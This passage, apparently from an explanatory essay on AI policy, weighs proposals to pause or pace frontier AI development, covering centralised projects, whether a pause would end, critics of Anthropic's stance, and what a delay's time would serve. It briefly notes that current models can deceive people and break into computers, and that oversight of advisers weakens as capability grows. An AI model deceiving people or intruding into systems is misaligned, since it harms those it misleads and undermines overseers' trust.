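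They could also merge their work into a single international project, so that nobody had secrets to protect. But whoever controlled that project might have more power than any government has ever had. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious ways a delay could do more harm than good. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, though a strong enough organisation could ignore the date. A delay could also do harm if democracies slowed down and authoritarian governments didn't, since these might then use AI to entrench themselves permanently.

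### Would a pause ever end?

Opponents of a pause disagree about how it would go wrong. Some, like wolajacy, expect it to become permanent. This has precedent, since many countries banned human reproductive cloning decades ago and few show any sign of lifting their bans. Carlsmith worries about almost the opposite, that some developers would evade a pause and it would then collapse.

Both could be right about different countries. If democracies stopped for good while others continued in secret, people would lose most of the benefits of a delay and still face the risk. Another danger is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends, because chips and algorithms may have improved during it without anyone combining them in a new model.

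Carlsmith would rather have rules that apply at every new level of capability than a single long pause. Developers would have to meet published, achievable standards, which a regulator could adjust if unapproved projects started to catch up. His proposal is close to Amodei's fifth principle. Pacing development this way also makes restarting easier, because the researchers and data centres stay in use and each new model is a smaller step.

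So far, investors don't seem to mind short delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay. But we can infer little from this about how investors would react to a pause of several years.

### When the leader asks everyone to slow down

Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Karpf agrees that a race driven by profit is dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows every company equally would tend to keep the leader in front.

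Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not just protecting its lead. Altman and Musk supported the plan although their companies were behind, and the proposed law would not apply to small newcomers until they approached the frontier. But the export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei could be sincere and still find it easier to believe in rules that suit his company. Even if pacing is a good idea, this is a good reason to give somebody outside the industry the power to block a model, as his second principle would.

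Other critics think Anthropic should stop. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports what advocates call SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which Scott Alexander has written against. Amodei answers that Anthropic can do more good by leading a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that this also draws the other companies into a faster race to superintelligence, and that Amodei admits a company can set a good example without being in first place.

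If Anthropic stopped building advanced AI, its rivals would continue, and the world might gain only a few months. But Anthropic could then spend all its resources on safety research that every company could use, and the shock of its decision might persuade governments to act. Nobody knows how likely governments are to do so, and Anthropic could probably try this only once.

### What would the time be for?

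The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked Senator Bernie Sanders what a pause would be for. Amodei thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers have real misbehaviour to study.

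There are several possible answers to Patel's question, and they call for different kinds of delay. Most of this table follows Carlsmith's discussion, with the last row added:

| Use of the time | How long it might take | What the rules would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, with AI doing much of the work | A few years | Capable models and plenty of chips for safety work |
| Making people more intelligent by biological means, so that they can solve alignment | More than a decade | Little use of AI, but research on human enhancement |
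| Copying human brains into software | Probably a long time, though AI could shorten it | AI for neuroscience, and chips to run the copies |
| Testing AI advisers | Months for some tests, years for others | Wide use of current models |

A pause meant to give enhanced humans time to solve alignment would have to last for decades, so it would require controls on research. If the goal is to do alignment research on current models, pacing development or pausing it briefly may be enough. A complete shutdown would be worse for that goal because researchers would lose access to the systems they want to study.

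Testing AI advisers would also take time, however fast AI becomes. Researchers would have to study officials for years to learn whether relying on AI weakens their judgement, and a three-year forecast takes three years to check. Meanwhile, governments could prepare secret tests and pay separate teams to train advisers on different texts.

But tests of one generation are a poorer guide to the next if it is much more capable, and oversight probably gets harder as the gap in ability grows. A limit like OpenAI's, if enforced, could keep advisers close enough to human ability for officials to catch some of their mistakes. Testing would therefore be more useful if the delay were split into waits after each new generation than if it were one long pause before a big jump.
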